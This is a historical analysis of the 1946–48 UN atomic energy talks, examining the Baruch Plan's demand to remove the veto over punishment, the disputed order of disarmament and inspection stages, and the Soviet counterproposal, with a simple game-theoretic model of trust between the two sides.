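Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a member that suffers an "armed attack" defend itself, alone or with allies, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A country hit by an atomic bomb and its allies could therefore fight back at once, even if a veto blocked action by the Council.

This right would come too late for a country whose cities the first bombs had destroyed. The third memorandum therefore suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include certain steps preliminary to the attack itself. If seizing a plant counted as such a step, Ruritania's neighbours could lawfully bomb the plant on the day the soldiers arrived, without needing a Security Council vote that could be vetoed.

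The idea was dangerous because each government would judge for itself, at least at first, whether a preliminary step had taken place, and a mistaken or dishonest accusation could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent. It also left action optional, because a state with a right to defend others can choose not to use it.

By the autumn Baruch's staff were working on the second difficulty. In November Acheson told John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly, that they were trying to read Article 51 as creating an obligation of self-defence as well as a right. Acheson did not think this new reading very important. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records Acheson saying that Herbert Swope, one of Baruch's closest associates, was sick of both sanctions and the veto and wanted to get away from them.

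### Consent and unanimity

The American delegation insisted that its proposal left the Charter's principle of unanimity intact. No country had to join the atomic treaty, and a permanent member that did would be agreeing freely, in advance, not to use its veto to escape the consequences of breaking it. The exception would apply only to atomic energy. The memorandum, which Papers Past's *Russia Rejects Plan* quoted at the time, added that controls would be wholly ineffective if a signatory could veto their enforcement.

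The memorandum's argument was sound on consent, since states often limit their own rights by treaty and the five permanent members would have done so knowingly. It was weaker on enforcement. A separate treaty could bind its signatories not to vote against punishment, but it could not by itself change the voting rule in the Charter. Only an amendment ratified by all five permanent members can do that. A state that had already seized a plant might also break its promise about voting, and the other members would then have to decide whether to count its vote. Leahy was more direct than the memorandum, telling Baruch that majority voting would involve "a repeal of the 'veto' provision" on this one problem.

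Gromyko rejected the whole scheme at a closed committee session on 24 July. He said the Security Council already had full power to control atomic energy and should take all final decisions on it. He argued that an independent Authority was irreconcilable with the Charter, and that the American proposal to treat atomic energy as an international matter conflicted with national sovereignty, one of the cornerstones of the United Nations. He defended the veto, saying it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members on any question of peace and security.

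Herbert Evatt, the Australian minister who was the UNAEC's first chairman, argued in a working paper (summarised in DFAT's *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*) that the Security Council's responsibility for peace was primary but not exclusive. An agency that supervised atomic plants from day to day could therefore act on its own in administrative matters without taking over any of the Council's functions. This argument works well for inspection and licensing but does not help with punishment, because the Charter gives the Council responsibility for economic sanctions and military action.

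Gromyko's objection was mainly political. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, who wrote a history of the postwar arms negotiations. Bechhoefer accepted that the American proposal would not legally alter the veto, but thought it conflicted with the Charter's premise that the great powers would stay united. To the Soviet Union, the proposal indicated an American decision "to attack the underlying basis of postwar settlements".

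Baruch also gave an assurance that he wanted only one exception to the veto, but in the same speech he hoped that success in controlling atomic weapons would lead to the control of other weapons. He compared this to a man who learns to say "A" and can then learn the rest of the alphabet. A Soviet reader could reasonably conclude that the exception would grow.

The exception also required a smaller sacrifice from the United States than from the Soviet Union, because most of the Council was friendly to the United States, which would seldom need its veto. American officers still saw the value of a veto where they might need one. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), General George Kenney proposed to Baruch's team on 22 August that the Council's Military Staff Committee should check whether each stage of the transition was complete. One merit of the idea was that it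 would retain the veto, and Ferdinand Eberstadt, a banker on the team, thought it a very good one for at least some conditions.

In December the dispute narrowed to a phrase in the draft of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's first report, which denied a wilful violator any legal right, "by veto or otherwise", to escape the consequences of breaking the treaty. The Commission recorded that its Working Committee could not agree on that phrase or on a Mexican amendment, under which the rule of unanimity would have no bearing on the Authority's work and no government could use a veto to obstruct inspection. The amendment covered the Authority's daily work but not punishment, so a country could accept majority voting among inspectors and still insist on its veto over war. Baruch wanted to exclude the veto from both the Authority's work and punishment. Kihss (1946) reported that the version the Commission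 adopted on 30 December denied any nation a veto over punishment.

### Four seizures

The Ruritanian example can show how much the veto would have mattered in practice. Suppose Ruritanian soldiers seize an Authority plant on 1 March and the Authority reports it to the Security Council the next day. By Baruch's estimate, the Council has a year before Ruritania has a bomb, and less if it has prepared in secret.

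With the veto in force, any permanent member can stop the Council from acting. This does not help a Ruritania without powerful friends, because none of the five has much reason to let a small country acquire the bomb. But if Ruritania is allied to the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union can block every resolution until the bomb is ready, with no worse consequence than some bad publicity.

Without the veto, little changes for a Ruritania with no allies. A Ruritania allied with the Soviet Union loses its protection, because seven votes are enough to punish it and Moscow can no longer block them just by voting no. The Soviet Union could still send troops to defend the plant, but it would have to risk war openly for a country that the Council had lawfully condemned.

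If the Soviet Union seized a plant on its own territory while the veto still applied, it could veto any Council action. The United States and its allies would then have to choose between accepting that the Soviet Union would have bombs within about a year and going to war without the Council's authority.

If the treaty has removed the veto, the Council can condemn the Soviet Union by seven votes and call for military action. The resolution makes a war lawful and may bring in some countries that would otherwise have stayed neutral, but the United States still has to decide whether to fight the same Soviet army.

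The veto would have made the most difference to a small state backed by a great power. American critics of Baruch paid little attention to this case because they were thinking about the Soviet Union itself.

### "Paper talk"

Acheson gave Ross the fullest version of the criticism on 2 November 1946. He said that Americans wanted an automatic sanction, but that no sanction was automatic and no marshal or sheriff could enforce the law against a state. He considered the comparison some people drew with opium control misleading, because a government could punish individual smugglers, but states could hardly be expected to police themselves.

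Acheson then asked who the violator might be. Small powers were "not our problem", and the possible aggressor in every American's mind was the Soviet Union. If it broke the treaty, he expected the world to divide almost immediately into two blocs. The Soviet Union would dominate Eastern Europe, India and probably China, and the United States would dominate Britain, Canada, Western Europe and probably Latin America. The result would be a rough balance of power and a war, which was the danger the world already faced without a treaty. He therefore considered talk of enforcement "paper talk", and thought that Baruch had made a difficult problem insoluble by emphasising it.

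Walter Lippmann, the most influential American newspaper columnist of the time, also held that punishing a great power meant war and that a voting rule could not change this. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, reached the same conclusion on more legal grounds. In a July 1946 letter to Truman, he called the veto irrelevant once the treaty was in force. He argued that if a country broke the treaty, for example by refusing inspection, the other signatories could respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, without the Council's permission.

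Wallace overlooked the Charter's ban on members using force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority. Under the ordinary meaning of Article 51, that ban would still have protected a country that had seized a plant but had not attacked anyone. His argument required the treaty to include something like the wider definition of "armed attack" that the third American memorandum had suggested. With that definition, his conclusion follows, and Baruch's demand for a veto-free vote becomes largely unnecessary.

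Acheson's version is stronger, but only for the great powers. He set aside small states because he did not think they were dangerous. Yet the officials who distrusted Moscow also worried about violations by its allies, and in those cases a Soviet veto could have protected the violator without a war. Even for the Soviet Union, Acheson's argument shows only that a vote without a veto could not guarantee punishment, not that it would have had no effect.

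### Whether the threat could deter

Baruch's proposal was strongest as a deterrent, since a threat can work even if no one carries it out. Leahy wrote in his letter that fear of punishment was the only promising way to make people want to comply with the treaty. He argued that even the most aggressive countries would "hesitate long" before becoming outlaws if retaliation by a majority of the United Nations was practically certain.

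The veto weakens such a threat before any violation occurs. A government with a veto knows that the Council will never act against it, and that hesitant countries can cite the Council's failure to act as a reason to stay out of the fighting. Without the veto, the Council could make a decision that all members had promised in the Charter to carry out. Some would break that promise, but a government planning a seizure could not know in advance how many. Acheson's forecast of two roughly equal blocs was consistent with this effect, because a few countries changing sides could upset the balance. He told Ross that the United States obviously had to set up an enforcement system, though it should not rely on it too heavily.

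Leahy's letter supports Baruch's plan less than it first appears to. Leahy wanted to outlaw the use of atomic bombs and to authorise atomic retaliation against any country that used them. Such a threat requires somebody to keep bombs. Baruch proposed to dispose of existing bombs once controls were working, and to punish violations long before any bomb had exploded.

His team had not resolved this when it met the officers on 22 August. Hancock said that its thinking had "not completely jelled" on whether any bombs should remain anywhere in the world, and the team wanted military advice on how to deal with a violator if none did. The officers and advisers disagreed:

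- Kenney wanted the United States to hold a stockpile in trust, available to a UN force when the Security Council called for it. Eberstadt doubted that other nations would accept this.
- General Lyman Lemnitzer feared that if no international body had bombs, a country would have more to gain by acquiring and using them.
- One of Baruch's advisers, named Gordon, pointed out that the existence of bombs would make the warning period very short, while destroying them all would lengthen it.
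- Admiral Richmond Turner replied that reprisals would be quicker and more effective if bombs still existed.
- General Charles Cabell suggested distributing bomb components among several powers, so that none could use them alone. Others objected that a great power might veto their assembly, and that even a simple majority vote would take too long.

Gordon and Turner had identified a real conflict between warning and punishment. If every bomb was gone, governments would have more time to respond to a violation, but only conventional weapons to respond with. The Soviet Union had kept large forces after the war while the United States had demobilised quickly, so American threats were least convincing in a conventional war. Keeping the bombs would make the threat stronger, but a violator might then seize a weapon as well as a factory. Two months after Baruch had promised "immediate, swift, and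 sure punishment", his team did not know what weapons the punishment would involve.

TIME made a simpler objection in December, that a nation "immoral enough to commit a major violation" would probably also refuse its punishment, whatever it had signed. That is true of a government that has already decided to cheat, but deterrence is meant for one that is still undecided. A veto-free vote would have made cheating somewhat riskier for an undecided government in Moscow. The larger risk was that the United States would decide to go to war, which the Soviet Union had to consider with or without the veto. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its main protection in the United Nations for a fairly small gain in deterrence.

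### The Soviet amendment of 1947

Early in 1947 the Soviet Union offered a concession on voting. One of its proposed amendments to the UNAEC's first report would have allowed the bodies responsible for control and inspection to work under their own rules, which would provide for majority decisions "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the United States should have explored what this phrase meant. Doing so might have moved the discussion from the veto to the powers of the control agency, which he considered a much less politically sensitive subject.

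Wu repeats this criticism and blames Baruch, who she says would accept nothing less than his original proposal. The dates do not support her, because a note to Truman in *Letter Accepting Resignation* gives Baruch's last day as American representative as 4 January 1947. His successors were therefore responsible for not pursuing the amendment that year, as were the State Department and the president, who directed American policy. The State Department (1948) names Frederick Osborn as the deputy representative by June 1948. Baruch was responsible only indirectly. He had made giving up the veto on punishment a condition of the American plan and, in his last week, had won the UNAEC's support for it, so his successors would have had to reopen a position that ten members had just endorsed.

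The amendment did narrow one gap. In July 1946 Gromyko had wanted the Security Council to make all final decisions on atomic energy, but the Soviet Union now accepted that inspectors need not wait for unanimity in every case. This brought it closer to the Mexican amendment of December. An American delegate could have asked whether a majority could order a visit to a suspected plant over the objections of the government concerned. If the Soviet Union had clearly agreed, the veto would no longer have applied to much of the inspection system, and if it had refused, other delegations would have seen how little its offer meant.

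Some evidence pointed to a refusal. In his March speech to the Security Council, Gromyko showed how little he trusted a majority in the control body. The commission in his June scheme could only investigate and recommend, so a majority vote there would have carried limited power. The amendment also preserved the Soviet veto over punishment. Any opening was for an agreement on how inspectors would vote, with each great power still able to block sanctions against itself. Acheson had already concluded that sanctions against a great power were worth little, and on his view the United States would have given up little by pursuing that opening. But American policy still treated inspectors' voting rules and the veto over sanctions as a single question.

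## Stages of transition and the American bombs

Penalties and voting rules would have mattered only once a control system existed. To reach that point, the United States would have had to give up bombs and plants it already owned, and the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and stop work on a bomb it did not yet have. Both governments accepted that this would take several steps. They disagreed about which country should make its concessions first, and the American government never decided, even privately, when it would take its own last step.

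### From Bush's plan to the Moscow wording

Vannevar Bush wrote the first American plan with distinct stages and sent it to Byrnes in November 1945. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, a UN agency would begin by spreading scientific information and giving scientists free access to basic research. The UN would then set up an inspection system, while governments gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants. They would exchange the most secret practical knowledge last, promising to use it only for commercial purposes. In the final stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

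The opening step concerned basic science, so it required about as much of one country as of another. But the bombs would stay in American hands until the end, and someone in Washington asked what to do with them in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively proposed that the United States keep producing explosive material but store it as metal bars instead of building it into bombs. It could announce this once the talks had made enough progress, and invite UN inspectors to check the bars when an inspection system was working. Power stations could use the material later. The only drawback they saw was that the United States would need time to prepare before it could use the material in bombs, and they thought other countries would find that delay reassuring.

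The suggestion covered new material and left open what would happen to the bombs already built. Until inspectors arrived, other countries would have had to take the American announcement on trust. Still, it would have given the Soviet Union some military reassurance well before the final stage, and Baruch's plan had no similar provision.

In December a committee under two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, turned Bush's stages into an official plan, which Byrnes took to Moscow. The committee loosened the order by allowing a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. The text that the foreign ministers agreed in Moscow returned to the stricter rule of the Three Nation Declaration, under which each stage had to succeed before the next began. A strict rule favours a country that makes its sacrifices late, because it can wait for proof at every step, while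 any quarrel over an unfinished stage delays what a country that made its sacrifices early was promised in return.

The Moscow rule applied only to the UNAEC's own work, and American officials knew this was awkward. Admiral Turner raised the problem when Baruch's team met American officers in August 1946, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946). He recalled that Senator Arthur Vandenberg had insisted on a clarification after seeing the General Assembly's resolution. Byrnes had then declared that the Authority itself would be set up in separate stages that kept a balance of security among the members. Turner wrongly believed that this was already in the Three Nation Declaration. The American claim to a staged transfer of control therefore rested partly on an assurance that Byrnes had given at home and that Molotov had never agreed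 to.

### A section the Board did not want to write

The first draft of the Acheson-Lilienthal report said little about stages except that a survey of raw materials had to come first, and Acheson's committee wanted more. According to Wu, Acheson saw the transition as a test of whether other countries would keep to the system. If everyone was "playing pool" at the end of one phase, the organisation would go on to the next, and if there was bad faith it would stop. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union that might wreck the plan for unrelated reasons, and did not want the United States to have given up its lead by then. Groves asked for the most explicit stages possible, to show where Americans would stand if someone double-crossed them.

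The Board of Consultants agreed that the transition to international control had to come in orderly steps but thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan. It wanted to leave the stages to negotiation so that the plan would not look purely American. Its members gave in and wrote the section on stages because otherwise someone else would have written it.

In the finished report, Barnard and colleagues separated the steps whose order the plan required from those that governments could arrange as they liked. Control of uranium and thorium had to come first. The Authority would also start its research early, and might need to begin keeping accounts of the American production plants. Five American possessions needed careful scheduling, though the Board proposed no date for any of them: raw materials, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the bombs, the undenatured fissile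 material, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

It justified this by arguing that the order of these transfers might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. The distinction is hard to maintain, because the order also determines what each country has left if the plan collapses halfway. The Board wrote that a breakdown would leave the United States "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", because there would be dangerous plants in the country throughout the transition. This was meant to reassure Americans, but a Soviet official could read it as a reason to refuse the plan.

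Acheson's committee added its own account of the steps in the report's cover letter. The table combines that letter with the report and Baruch's later conditions.

| Point in the transition | What the Soviet Union would give up | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UNAEC | Nothing specified | Enough theoretical information for others to judge the plan |
| The Authority comes into being | Secrecy about its uranium and thorium, then control of them | The same secrecy, and most of its remaining scientific secrets; control of its ore at a date left open |
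| The Authority is ready to run plants | The right to run dangerous plants of its own | Its production know-how; Oak Ridge and Hanford at a date left open |
| Controls and penalties are working | The right to have atomic weapons, at a date left open | The making of bombs and the existing stock, at a date left open |
| The Authority takes up research on explosives | Any weapons research of its own | The design of the bomb |

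The American disclosures in the first row had some military value. The committee estimated that they might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise arm itself within five. The letter stated that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs either when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. The plan required a halt "at some stage", which the American government would choose under its own constitutional processes and in the light of the world situation. Other governments therefore had no date or event after which they could demand that production stop.

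### Baruch's conditions

In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch answered this open question with a set of conditions. Governments would first have to agree on an adequate control system, including renunciation of the bomb as a weapon, put it into effective operation, and set up punishments for violations. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of the existing ones "pursuant to the terms of the treaty", and make sure the Authority had full information on how to produce atomic energy.

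Baruch's conditions tied the end of American bomb production to the dispute over the veto. He would accept only punishments that no permanent member could block, so his conditions could not be met as long as the Soviet Union rejected such punishments. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had not linked the two, and would have let the United States stop production early as a gesture, or late as a precaution, without first settling how to punish violators.

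Baruch did not define "effective operation". He said that the Authority's charter should either fix the stages or provide a way of moving from one to the next. The first American memorandum to the UNAEC added that the charter should state when, and on what conditions, national possession of atomic weapons would become illegal. Wu found that neither this memorandum nor the second took the matter any further. The American delegation had no draft schedule of its own when it asked other governments to help write one.

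At the August meeting with the officers, Hancock expected to need specific proposals on the stages of transition within three or four weeks. The State Department notes of the discussion show that the Americans were far from agreeing on any. Turner said that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, only to dispose of them late in the process under a treaty. He thought it might be dangerous that the public believed otherwise, and wanted the final opinion of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before anyone made a firmer promise. General Matthew Ridgway understood that the United States would give up its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith through every stage. Groves had worked out that the process would take at least five years, even if the stages overlapped.

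Turner was right about the formal proposal, but Baruch had also told the UNAEC that the United States was ready to "proscribe and destroy" the weapon if the world joined in a pact. Baruch repeated this intention in an October speech and asked why America alone should disarm as a gesture of goodwill. By then the public pledge was fairly clear about what would happen to the bombs, but it still had no date.

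By Groves's figure, the Soviet Union would have had to go without atomic weapons and admit inspectors for five years or more while the United States kept its bombs. Bush and Conant had expected the Soviet Union to need less time than that to build a bomb if there were no treaty.

### Who would declare a stage complete

Hancock thought no other country would accept Ridgway's position, because the United States alone would judge whether others had shown good faith, and so would alone decide when to disarm. He expected the treaty to state the conditions precisely and to name the body that would decide whether countries had met them, perhaps the Authority. Kenney's proposal to use the Military Staff Committee would have kept the American veto, but Groves pointed out that the committee would probably have to rely on the Authority's evidence, since only the Authority would understand many of the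 technical questions.

The UNAEC majority instead proposed that the commission itself supervise the transition and decide when one stage was complete and the next should begin. Wu quotes the provision from the third report, which repeated it word for word from the first. Because the commission did not need great-power unanimity, it could have moved the United States towards disarmament before Washington was satisfied. This was a real concession on paper, but ten of the twelve members usually voted with the United States, so the Soviet Union had more reason to worry. If the majority found Soviet cooperation with the uranium survey incomplete, it could delay the next stage indefinitely while the United States kept its bombs.

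The majority proposed that countries eliminate atomic weapons in the last stage, at the point in the development of the control system that would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected all participating states. This wording included no test that an outsider could apply, such as how many mines the Authority must have surveyed or how long inspections must have run without a serious incident. The governments disagreed about whether the safeguards made every state secure, so the formula would have reopened that dispute at the end of the process.

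Barnard and colleagues had mentioned more exact conditions that a charter could set, such as a minimum number of years before a given step, or a requirement that the Authority certify that it had satisfactory control of raw materials before it took on other work. The UNAEC's majority did not work out such details, explaining in 1948 that there was no use in doing so until the governments had agreed on basic principles. The Soviet delegates, however, considered the date on which the American bombs would be eliminated to be one of those principles.

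A dispute in 1947 over what "destruction" of the bombs meant made the problem worse. The UNAEC's first report had proposed to "dispose" of bombs by taking apart the mechanism and using the nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union proposed an amendment that called for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons but did not mention the fuel. The American representative replied that control of the fuel was the real issue. The Soviet representative agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel, but would not discuss controlling it separately from destroying the weapons.

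The American was right about the technology, because fissile material was the hardest part of a bomb to obtain and a country that kept it could build new mechanisms. Read literally, the Soviet amendment would have let the United States break up its bombs and keep the material it needed to replace them. But his answer also confirmed the Soviet delegates' suspicion that the United States would not destroy even the mechanisms until a control system existed to receive the fissile material.

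### Armies, bombs and Bikini

Americans had military reasons for giving up their bombs last. When the war ended, Congress and the public wanted the troops home. Within nine months the army shrank from over eight million to under two million, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Bush argued in Acheson's committee that demobilization had left the bomb as the main source of American military power, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the whole control system came into force at once, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power.

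Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. Taken literally, this was a condition that the American plan could never meet, since the Board itself estimated that a country could still seize a plant and arm itself in about a year. Truman may only have meant that he wanted reliable controls first. But he wrote about what other countries could do, and no inspector could certify that they would never be able to make a bomb.

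Stages would only postpone the imbalance Bush feared. After the last stage, the United States would have no bombs and the Soviet Union would still have the larger army, unless the Americans had rebuilt their own forces or both sides had agreed to reduce theirs. The UNAEC's mandate did not cover conventional forces. If the United States relied on the bomb to make up for having fewer soldiers, it would have had a reason to delay the final step however well the controls worked.

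The United States also had far fewer bombs than the debate suggested. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, it had two at the end of 1945 and nine in 1946. The nine had a combined yield of 0.18 megatons, or about 20 kilotons each, roughly that of the Nagasaki bomb. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, had earlier given similar figures, with at least nine bombs of the Nagasaki type by the end of June 1946. It describes serious shortages of parts, including the high-explosive castings that compress the plutonium. The laboratories could not make these castings to an acceptable standard until April 1947. The improved model that followed was still too large and heavy, and it took crews a long time to assemble. By one estimate, the parts in stock in April 1947 were enough for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

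If the United States had dismantled this stock in 1946, it could soon have replaced most of what it lost. Its real advantage was its plants, its fissile material and the people who knew how to use them. This weakens both the case for treating the bombs as the last and greatest American sacrifice and the Soviet case for demanding their destruction first. But the size of the stock was secret, so Soviet planners could not know how little they had to fear from it.

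The American stockpile also grew during the negotiations, to 13 bombs in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to Energy Department figures. Baruch had not promised to stop production during the talks, but each year of delay increased the number of bombs the United States would eventually have to surrender and gave the Soviet government less reason to believe it would do so.

In the summer of 1946 the United States publicly showed its continued interest in atomic weapons by testing two bombs at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific. It exploded the first above a fleet of target ships on 1 July, just over two weeks after Baruch's speech, and the second under water on 25 July, within about a day of Gromyko's rejection of the American plan in committee. The tests were meant to show how warships would stand up to atomic attack. The country had only about nine bombs at the time. Henry Wallace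 counted the tests among the actions that made the United States seem to be paying only lip service to peace. The United States expected to keep the bomb for at least five more years, so it had an ordinary military reason to test it, but that would have done little to reassure the Soviet government, which was being asked to disarm first.

### Wallace's "two cards"

Wallace's letter to Truman of 23 July, which also called the veto irrelevant, contained a more damaging criticism of the stages. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" in the atomic talks. One was American ignorance of its research, and the other was American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, factories, long-range aircraft and overseas bases. Yet it wanted the Soviet Union to show both cards at the start, and the Americans would then decide whether to continue the game. Wallace wanted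 a treaty that set out a definite sequence of events.

The Department of Commerce published the letter on 18 September, when it seemed likely to leak. *Wallace Again*, a press report from Washington that day, noted Wallace's assumption that the United States had far greater bargaining power than the Soviet Union. He favoured seeking an agreement even though the Soviet government might prefer to stall until it had caught up. The two points are connected because a much stronger country is better able to take the first risk, and it loses most by waiting if its lead will not last.

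Baruch was furious, and on 2 October he told reporters that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the deadlock.

Baruch had a stronger argument than Wallace on one point. He had said in June that the charter should fix the stages or the means of moving between them, so the United States would have had no legal right to obtain the Soviet disclosures and then withdraw. Wallace also left out what the Americans would disclose early. Their scientific information had some value to a country working on a bomb, and the survey of raw materials would have covered American territory as well as Soviet.

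Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of the steps as a "hidden U.S. veto". Because the United States would give up little in the early stages, it could abandon the process partway through and lose almost nothing, whatever it had signed. The Soviet Union could not take back the secrets it had disclosed, and a map of its uranium deposits would be just as useful to American planners after the treaty had failed.

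Wallace may have understated the Soviet sacrifice. Baruch wanted the Authority to take control of the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks, so the Soviet Union would have had to disclose its uranium and then hand it over. A secret Soviet bomb project would have lost its lawful supply of ore early in the transition, while the Americans still had finished bombs and a stock of fissile material.

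### A threshold for trust

The dispute over order can be put in a simple model, in which each side decides whether to take its next step. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other side finishing the whole process. The value of full agreement is V, the value of stopping now is S, and L is the value of being let down after taking the next step. Going on is worth V with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, so a side goes on only if

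pV + (1 − p)L ≥ S.

Rearranging gives the least trust it needs:

p ≥ (S − L)/(V − L).

The following numbers are illustrative and do not measure anything in 1946. Suppose full agreement is worth 10 to each side and stopping now is worth 4. The side that moves first exposes itself while the other still has its main advantage, so being let down is worth −2 to it. It needs p, the probability that the other side follows through, to be at least (4 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 0.5. The side that moves last has already received most of what it wanted, so being let down is worth 3 to it, and it needs p to be at least (4 − 3)/(10 − 3), or about 0.14.

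Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would move first, by opening its territory and giving up control of its uranium. The Soviet counterproposal of June 1946 reversed this order, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and then depend on the Soviet Union to agree to controls. Wu notes that the Soviet Union itself recognised that once a first agreement had banned the bomb, nothing could guarantee a second one on control. If the second agreement never came, the United States would face the Soviet armies without its bombs.

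| Order of steps | Trust the Soviet Union needs | Trust the United States needs |
|---|---|---|
| American plan: survey and controls first, bombs last | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Soviet plan: bombs first, controls afterwards | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Smaller steps taken together, with L = 2 for both | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If each side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will finish, each would accept its own plan and reject the other's. The talks would then fail even if both sides wanted full agreement and sincerely described their own proposals as fair. A government's refusal to go first is therefore weak evidence that it did not want an agreement. Its willingness to go last is also weak evidence that it did want one, because going last requires very little trust.

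The result depends heavily on S, the value of stopping. If the Americans valued their existing monopoly at 7 instead of 4, they would need p to be at least 0.57 even when they moved last. If a government prefers building its own bomb to full agreement, S exceeds V, the required probability exceeds 1, and no order of steps will persuade it. The model does not show which governments had that preference.

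### Smaller steps at the same time

If both sides took smaller steps together, neither would be very exposed at any one moment. In the illustration, if L, the value to each side of being let down, is 2, both need p to be at least 0.25, so two governments with 30 per cent trust would go on. If still smaller steps raise L to 3.5, the threshold falls to about 0.08. Each completed step would also give both sides some evidence of good faith, as Acheson had hoped the stages would.

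The Americans had some of the pieces of such a scheme. The United States could have stored new explosive material as bars, as Bush and Groves suggested, while the Soviet Union admitted geologists to its first mining districts. The Authority could have started keeping accounts at Oak Ridge and Hanford in the same months. At the August meeting, Ferdinand Eberstadt of Baruch's team proposed that the United States might first hold its bombs in trust, then transfer them to a UN force, and finally see them destroyed. He said everyone would have to take calculated risks along the way and the aim should be to keep those risks as balanced as possible. But his proposal covered only the American bombs and did not match each step with a Soviet one.

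Matching stages of American disarmament to stages of Soviet inspection would have been hard, because nobody had a way to decide how many bombs the United States should give up in return for a survey of the Urals. With only nine bombs, each one was more than a tenth of the stock, and dismantling them in stages would have revealed how small the stock was. American officials who relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet armies would have been reluctant to disclose that number. Production would also have had to stop early, because otherwise the factories could have replaced each bomb that was dismantled, but Baruch's conditions put the halt in production at the end.

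Small steps also protect a country only if it finds out quickly that the other side is cheating. Suppose that, in the illustration, a side loses 0.5 for each step it takes before discovering a betrayal. If it discovers the betrayal after one step, it is left with 3.5 and needs little trust to begin. If the betrayal stays hidden for eight steps, the loss reaches 4, L falls to zero, and the threshold rises to 0.4, most of the way back to that of the side that moves first. The United States would therefore have needed inspectors able to find undeclared Soviet plants from the first exchange. Soviet officials would have needed the same assurance about undeclared American bombs or fissile material. The Soviet offer of 1948 to bring a ban and a control treaty into force together did not by itself provide either assurance, because two treaties can begin on the same day and still require one side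 to expose itself years before the other.

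## The Soviet counterproposal and the talks to 1948

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko gave the UNAEC two documents, a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) and a *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946). They set out the Soviet order of steps, in which governments would sign a ban on atomic weapons at once and committees would discuss how to enforce it.

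### The draft convention

Gromyko quoted the main clauses of the draft again two years later, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Signatories would promise not to use atomic weapons "in any circumstances whatsoever" and would prohibit making or storing them. They would destroy their stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention taking effect. Any breach would be a most serious international crime against humanity, and each signatory would pass laws within six months to punish violators severely.

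| Clause | What the United States would have had to do | What the Soviet Union would have had to do | How other countries could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use | Give up using the bomb, even in reply to an atomic attack | The same, once it had a bomb | An explosion would be obvious |
| No production or storage | Stop making bombs | End its secret bomb project | The draft provided no means |
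| Destruction within three months | Destroy about nine bombs | Nothing, since it had none | The draft provided no means |
| Criminal laws within six months | Pass a law | Pass a law | The law would be public, but each government would decide whom to prosecute |

The two deadlines were inconsistent. A signatory had to destroy its bombs within three months but had six months to make hiding one a crime. The criminal law also targeted the wrong offender. It might deter an official or manufacturer who acted without permission, but a government that secretly built bombs was unlikely to prosecute itself.

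The second Soviet document covered what the draft convention left out. According to the cable that Evatt's delegation sent home that evening, which DFAT published, Gromyko wanted two committees. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would prepare agreements like the draft convention and consider how to police production, organise control and devise sanctions. The Soviet proposals therefore included control from the first day but set no deadline for it, while the American bombs were to be destroyed within three months. The first committee would also have dealt with industrial methods before any safeguards were in place, although the Three Nation Declaration had promised to share them only after safeguards existed.

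Gromyko ended by stressing unanimity among the great powers, without explicitly addressing the veto. The other speakers that day supported Baruch. On 21 June the Soviet press printed a report by the news agency Tass that named six delegations in favour of the American proposals and quoted most of Gromyko's speech. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, noticed that Soviet newspapers had not yet reported what Baruch had proposed (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

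### The argument for banning first

Gromyko defended this order of steps for two years. In June 1948 he told the Council that governments must agree on the purpose of control before they set up any controls. He argued that the only possible purpose was to stop the production and use of atomic weapons, so a control system without a ban would be meaningless.

This is true, but it does not settle when the ban should take effect. Governments can agree on a treaty's purpose and still have all its clauses take effect together, or the ban last. The UNAEC majority accepted the purpose, and Baruch's proposals of December 1946 included a ban on producing, possessing and using atomic weapons.

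His argument about delay was better. In February, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he said that a comprehensive system of control would take time to work out even if the talks went fairly smoothly. Eight months had already gone by, and the bomb was still legal. He argued that a ban would strengthen trust between governments and make the other questions easier to settle, and that work on control could continue after it was signed. The American stockpile did grow in each year of the talks, so the delay did not affect the two sides equally.

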